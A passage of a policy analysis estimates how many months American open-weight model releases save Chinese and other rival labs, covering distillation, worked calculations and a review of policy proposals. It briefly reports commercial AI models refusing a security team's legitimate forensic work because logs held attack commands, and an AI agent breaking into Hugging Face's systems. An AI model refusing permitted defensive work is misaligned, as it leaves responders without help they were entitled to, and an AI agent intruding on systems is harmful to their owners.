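The last possibility is that the American model makes different mistakes from K3. A lab that trains a student only on K3's answers can't teach it to solve problems that K3 always gets wrong. Suppose K3 solves 700 of 1,000 problems and Muse Spark Open solves 620, including 40 that K3 missed. Using both models as teachers would give the lab correct answers to 740 problems.

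But K3 might solve some of those 40 on a second attempt. A fair test gives K3 as many attempts as the two models have together and counts only the problems K3 still can't solve. The lab can then train two student models on the same number of examples, one with answers from K3 alone and one with answers from both models, and compare them on new problems. If the student models do equally well, the second model's answers added nothing.

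Nobody appears to have published such tests for Muse Spark Open. The few figures available suggest that it would save Moonshot or Z.ai days or weeks of development. A smaller Chinese company could gain more, but it can get most of the same help from K3 and GLM 5.3, often with documentation in Chinese.

### American use of Chinese models

American companies now build on open Chinese models, as Chinese companies once did with Meta's Llama. For example, Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

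In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team used AI models to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that commercial models refused the work because the requests contained real attack commands. The team finished it with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Nobody has measured how much the choice of GLM 5.2 mattered, and another open model might have worked too.

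Researchers outside China use Chinese open models less than other open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* estimates that among 2026 papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent used a Chinese open model and 18.5 percent used another open model. But in papers that compare several model families, Qwen appeared more often than Llama, in 62.1 percent of papers compared with 41.3 percent.

American labs can also learn from Chinese papers, such as DeepSeek's on multi-head latent attention and GRPO. Closed labs rarely disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much they have adopted from these papers.

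American use of Chinese open models doesn't change how much time an American release saves a Chinese lab, but it does affect the gap between the two countries. If an American release brings a Chinese lab's next model forward by a week and a Chinese release brings an American start-up's forward by three months, the exchange has helped the start-up more.

If an American company publishes a model that it built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, Chinese labs already have the starting point and can gain only from the additional training. The analyst should therefore compare the new model with K2.5 and its Chinese successors. If the company doesn't disclose where the weights came from, the analyst can test them for common descent.

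### If an American company published a leading closed model

Other American models could still help Chinese users even if the gain from Muse Spark Open is zero. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis scored the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 56 and 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. K3 narrowed that gap later in the month but didn't close it. Meta has stronger closed models too. Its *Muse Spark* reports a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 88.8 for Muse Spark 1.3, and Lambert thinks only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is ahead of Meta's newer Muse Wonder models on traditional benchmarks.

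In scaling01's forecast, a Chinese model matches Anthropic's Mythos Preview in early March 2027, with a 90 percent range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If Anthropic had published the weights when it announced the model on April 7, 2026, the access gain could have been at most 11 months (range about 9 to 14). If it had waited until October 15, the limit would have been just under 5 months (range about 2 to 8). Each month of delay lowers the limit by a month, so a developer can reduce a rival's access gain to almost nothing by publishing late enough.

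The gain can also return for particular tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was far worse than the leading American models at cyberattacks, and it is also weak at advanced mathematics. An American open model that excelled at either could save a Chinese user months, even if its overall score was lower than K3's.

### Whether Chinese labs will keep publishing

If Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, an American release would be worth more to everyone who depends on those models. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control.

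The releases will probably continue. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in July 2026. Webster thinks the government could have stopped companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or K3, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable. Open models also win Chinese companies foreign users, investors and staff.

Moonshot also has a practical reason to release its weights. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Once the weights were public, companies with more chips could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. This reason would weaken if Chinese labs got all the chips they wanted.

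Other signs suggest that Beijing may restrict open models. In the same speech, Xi called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster traces Xi's phrase about open source to a 2017 plan from before large language models, so it may not be a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He finds it more plausible that Beijing would act if open models became capable of serious cyberattacks on Chinese interests.

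Lambert reports that people in the industry were asking in October why Moonshot and Z.ai had released nothing since K3 and GLM 5.3. The gap is weak evidence of a change in release policy, since GLM 5.3 was only two months old and DeepSeek took seven months between V2 and V3. Companies may also hold models back for commercial reasons. Lambert notes that several open-model developers already use licences that claim a share of the revenue when others sell access to their models.

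A halt to Chinese open releases would affect Chinese labs and other countries' labs differently. Moonshot can use its own models before publishing them, or without publishing them at all, so its access gain from an American release would stay at zero as long as its private models were at least as good. A comparison of public models can therefore only overstate a Chinese lab's gain.

A lab in Russia or Iran with no comparable model of its own depends on what other countries publish or sell. Today it can download K3 as easily as a lab in Shanghai can, so Muse Spark Open adds little. If Chinese companies kept their next models private, the Russian or Iranian lab would still have K3, but each American open model better than K3 would give it something it couldn't download elsewhere. The same release could then save a Russian lab a year without saving a Chinese lab any time, so an analyst would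 need a separate estimate for each country.

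## Combining the estimates and using them in a release decision

An analyst can estimate how much time a release saves a rival lab in three ways: from trends and expert judgement, from the work the release spares the lab, or from how long the rival took to catch up with earlier models. If all three give about two months, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they use much of the same data. The trends and the catch-up times come from the same models' scores. Converting saved computation into months requires a rate of progress, which researchers estimate partly from those models too.

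Suppose three estimates of the same gain each have a margin of error of m months, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The margin of error of the average is

m × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If m is 3 months, the average has a margin of 1.7 months at ρ = 0, 2.6 months at ρ = 0.6, and 3 months at ρ = 1. Nobody has measured ρ for these methods, so it is safer to assume a high value.

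Averaging only makes sense for estimates of the same quantity. If a trend gives six months and a count of saved work gives two, the trend figure may include the effect of the news, or the count may have missed a failed training run that the lab would otherwise have had to repeat. Reporting the average of four months would hide the disagreement. Follow times don't belong in the average because they aren't estimates of the gain, but they help set an upper limit on it.

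Often the best approach is to use each method for a different part of the estimate.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model in March 2027 that scores 60 on a private programming test. Otherwise, the company would sell hosted access to the model outside the rival state. The question is how many months sooner the release would let the rival's best lab train its own model that scores 60. All the figures are invented.

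The lab's best model scores 50, and its scores have been rising by 20 points a year, so at that rate it would reach 60 in six months. Chinese labs have recently taken four to nine months to match leading American models, so six months is plausible. An engineer who knows the lab thinks the lab would need one month to get the released model running and two more to train its own model with the released one as a teacher. The release therefore saves the lab 6 − 3 = 3 months.

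That assumes the lab has no other model whose outputs it can train on. If it already trains on the outputs of closed models, it might reach 60 in four months without the release, so the release would save it only one month.

For Chinese labs, the evidence on this point is disputed. Caixin Global (2026) reports that three American security agencies called distillation "the core" of the strategy of six Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Several leading labs deny relying on it. If the analyst puts the chance that the lab has another teacher at 50 percent, the expected gain is

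0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 months

Since neither case gives two months, the analyst should report the one and the three as well as the average.

To see which input matters most, let M be the months the lab would need to match the model without the release or another teacher, U the months it needs to exploit the weights, s the months another teacher would save it, and p the chance that it has one. Then

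expected gain = (1 − p) × max(0, M − U) + p × max(0, M − s − U)

The term max(0, …) replaces a negative result with zero, because a lab that can get there faster on its own can ignore the weights. The formula leaves out the time a lab would lose if it gave up its own project and then struggled with the weights. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Expected gain |
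|---|---|---|---|
| Months to match the model (M) | 6 | 4 and 9 | 0.5 and 5 months |
| Months to exploit the weights (U) | 3 | 5 and 1 | 0.5 and 4 months |
| Chance of another teacher (p) | 50% | 90% and 10% | 1.2 and 2.8 months |
| Months the other teacher saves (s) | 2 | 3 and 1 | 1.5 and 2.5 months |

The result is most sensitive to the assumed date when the lab would have matched the model without the release, so the analyst should state that date next to the estimate and spend any remaining time refining it.

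More than one input can also be wrong at once. Suppose M is 4, 6 or 9 months and U is 1, 3 or 5 months, with each middle value twice as likely as either of the others. With even odds on the teacher, the average gain is 2.5 months. The gain is zero in 19 percent of cases and at least six months in 12.5 percent. The average exceeds two months partly because M could be three months above its middle value but only two months below it, and partly because the gain can't be negative.

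This calculation treats M and U as unrelated, but a lab with weak engineers would probably be slow at both. If they always rise and fall together, the gain stays between one and four months. Dependence between these two inputs makes the result more certain because the formula subtracts one from the other, unlike dependence between the methods, which makes their average less certain.

The inputs can change within months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November 2026 that Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. If such defences cut the chance of another teacher to 20 percent, the expected gain in the example rises to 2.6 months. If a chip shortage also raises M to eight months and U to four, the expected gain is 3.6 months. An open release is therefore more valuable to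 a rival when its other routes have been closed.

The estimate also needs a separate line for each actor. Suppose a ministry in the rival state only wants to run a model this capable, and needs two months to install any model. Without the release, it waits six months for the best lab to finish, another month for the lab to publish, and two more for installation, so it has the model running after nine months instead of two. The access gain is seven months, or five if the lab has another teacher. If a developer elsewhere were going to publish an equally good model in April, the gain would be only one month.

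| Rival | Type of gain | Estimate | Range | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best lab | Development | 2 months | 0 to 5 | When the lab would have matched the model |
| Ministry | Access | 6 months | 1 to 7 | Whether anyone else publishes a comparable model first |

### Checking someone else's estimate

A reader who can't redo the calculation can still check six things:

1. **A stated baseline.** In the example, if the company would otherwise have sold access in the rival state, the lab could have trained on the model's text anyway. The three-month case would then no longer apply.
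2. **A named actor.** "Two months for China" is wrong for the ministry, which gains six.
3. **Evidence of use.** Tests on the weights or a detailed technical report can show that a lab used a release. A general claim can't. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, wrote in June that distillation lets Chinese developers make "faster and larger capability gains" than they would independently. That gives a direction but no size. CNAS also points out that other Chinese labs can then distil from the first lab's model, so a lab may benefit without ever touching the American one.
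4. **No double counting.** The ministry's six months already include the time the best lab would take, so adding the lab's two months to them would be meaningless.
5. **A comparison with the best model already available.** This has to be up to date. By late November, Tom's Hardware listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model, so an October estimate that used K3 needs another look.
6. **A prediction that someone can check later.** The example implies that the lab will have its own model scoring 60 by June 2027. If it doesn't, either the lab ignored the weights or the analyst was wrong about how quickly it could use them.

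Even a correct prediction for June wouldn't confirm the estimate that the lab would have needed six months without the release. An analyst can test this kind of estimate by forecasting when the lab will match a model whose weights nobody has published, then recording the error once it does. After several forecasts, the typical error shows how wide the range around M should be.

### From months to a decision

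In 2024, NTIA and Kapoor et al. both argued for judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to those that already exist. NTIA found too little evidence at the time to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring instead. American companies still published some of the strongest open models then, so the same approach can give a different answer today.

The time a release saves a rival is one part of its marginal risk. As a simple sketch, let B be the benefits of a release, g the rival's gain in months, h the harm from each of those months, and m the harm from everyone else who misuses the model. Then

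net benefit = B − g × h − m

With invented values of B = 10, g = 2, h = 1 and m = 5, the net benefit is 3. If m is 12 instead, the release does more harm than good even when the rival gains nothing. If m stays at 5 and the rival gains six months but B is 15, the release still has a net benefit of 4.

A small gain to a rival therefore doesn't show that the other risks are small. A state with a good model of its own may gain nothing from a release that gives a criminal group its first capable tool. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe an attack in which, according to public reports, someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. That harm doesn't depend on how much the model sped up any state's labs. CNAS (2026) likewise recommends judging Chinese systems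 by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

A large gain to the rival also doesn't settle how large the benefits are, since defenders may gain even more. Commey compares the two groups by how likely each is to still lack a substitute for the model after a given time. At the paper's illustrative rates, a sophisticated adversary has a 39 percent chance of still lacking one after a year, and a typical defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore adds more to defenders' capability. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes quickly and adversaries slowly. At rates of 1.5 a year for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, a release adds almost four times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'.

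### Commey's comparison of four policies

Commey combines these effects into one measure of welfare and uses it to compare four policies for handling a finished model. The table gives each policy's score at the paper's baseline, and less negative scores are better. The last column shows how often each policy scored best across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread over ranges that Commey chose.

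| Policy | Baseline score | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% of combinations |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the ranges, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of combinations when Commey narrows every range and in 32.3 percent when Commey widens them, which is almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. Quoting only the middle design could make the case for open release look much clearer than it is.

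The adversary's speed matters, but other inputs matter at least as much. Controlled access is best in 25.3 percent of combinations when adversaries are slowest to find substitutes, and in 12.9 percent when they are fastest. Its share rises from 2.5 percent at the lowest level of misuse by less capable attackers to 38.2 percent at the highest, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the assumed benefits of openness grow. A developer that estimated only the rival's gain would not address the larger sources of disagreement.

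Default safeguards do well in the model even though Commey assumes that a sophisticated adversary can remove them. They still deter casual misuse, though they burden legitimate users somewhat.

Early access for defenders helps only if they finish installing protections before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, the adversary finds a substitute at a rate of λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

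μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The length of a head start is a poor guide to whether it will work unless we also know how fast the rival and the defenders move. For a rival that needs six months on average, λ is 2. With Commey's value of 2.5 for μ, a six-month head start would work about half the time. If defenders were much slower (μ = 0.5) and the rival needed only three months on average, even a full year would work in only 11 percent of cases.

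A company can't use Commey's scores to decide what to do, because the inputs are assumptions. The paper recommends writing down who is affected, what each group could use instead, and which events, such as a fall in running costs, would be reasons to reconsider the decision. Developers may have to do this without the government's help, because the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

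### The case for open weights in the July letter

Twenty-five organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Hugging Face, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on July 24, 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it to oppose a possible American ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI.

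The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They accept that a developer can't control weights after publishing them. They also defend distillation as a widely used technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

They don't estimate how much American releases speed up foreign labs. They also don't mention China, an omission that CNAS (2026) criticized in August. But they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", which suggests they think restrictions would help foreign developers more than releases do. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that penalizing open models at home would cede leadership in them to other countries. This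 is plausible while the strongest open models are Chinese, but it would be harder to defend for an American model well ahead of anything Chinese labs have.

### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic was not among the original 25 signatories. Commey classifies its position as control triggered by capability, citing a 2024 essay, *The case for targeted regulation*, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this approach, a developer must test a model more thoroughly and guard its weights more closely once the model passes a defined capability level. Commey objects that a rule based on capability alone is incomplete, because two equally capable models can warrant different treatment if a rival already has a substitute for one of them.

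Anthropic's evidence about Chinese labs is a count of their exchanges with Claude, which can't be converted into months of speedup. If Anthropic is right, a lab that gains a lot from limited, covert access to a model would presumably also gain from the unlimited access that open weights provide. But a lab that already has a strong teacher model gains less from another one, as in the one-month case in the example.

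### The Manhattan Institute's scheduled releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes giving American labs the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The institute thinks developers currently choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

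The released models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The institute calls this range narrow. Models that beat the Chinese alternatives would also give Chinese users access to something better than they have now. The institute cites the lag UK AISI reports on cyber tasks and an Institute for Progress estimate about distillation from closed models, but neither measures the effect of the proposed releases.

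A predictable schedule would help Chinese labs plan as well. If the lab in the example prepared its software in advance and needed two months instead of three to exploit the weights, its expected gain would rise from two months to three. Evaluators could reduce the gain by delaying each release, but the model would then be less competitive.

### The November House report

On November 20, 2026, the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The chairmen worry most that cheap Chinese models will make the United States dependent on Chinese technology, the way small phone carriers once came to depend on Huawei's equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive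 functions in critical infrastructure.

The committees believe that access to American models has sped up Chinese labs. They found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But the figures in the chairmen's foreword measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, not how much time that access saved. The chairmen write that an American developer judged Zhipu's newest open model comparable at building cyber exploits to Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier, and that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity.

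The committees also propose a national initiative to help the United States build better open models of its own. It would give developers public computing power, federal customers and lawful access to frontier models for training. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) considers this the committees' best idea and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against it.

This recommendation is in tension with the finding about extraction. An open model trained on the outputs of the best closed ones would have some of their abilities, and a Chinese lab could download it and learn from it without fraudulent accounts. The effect could be large if the initiative succeeds. If the released model in the worked example scored 65 rather than 60, the lab would take nine months to match it instead of six. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected gain would rise from two months to five.
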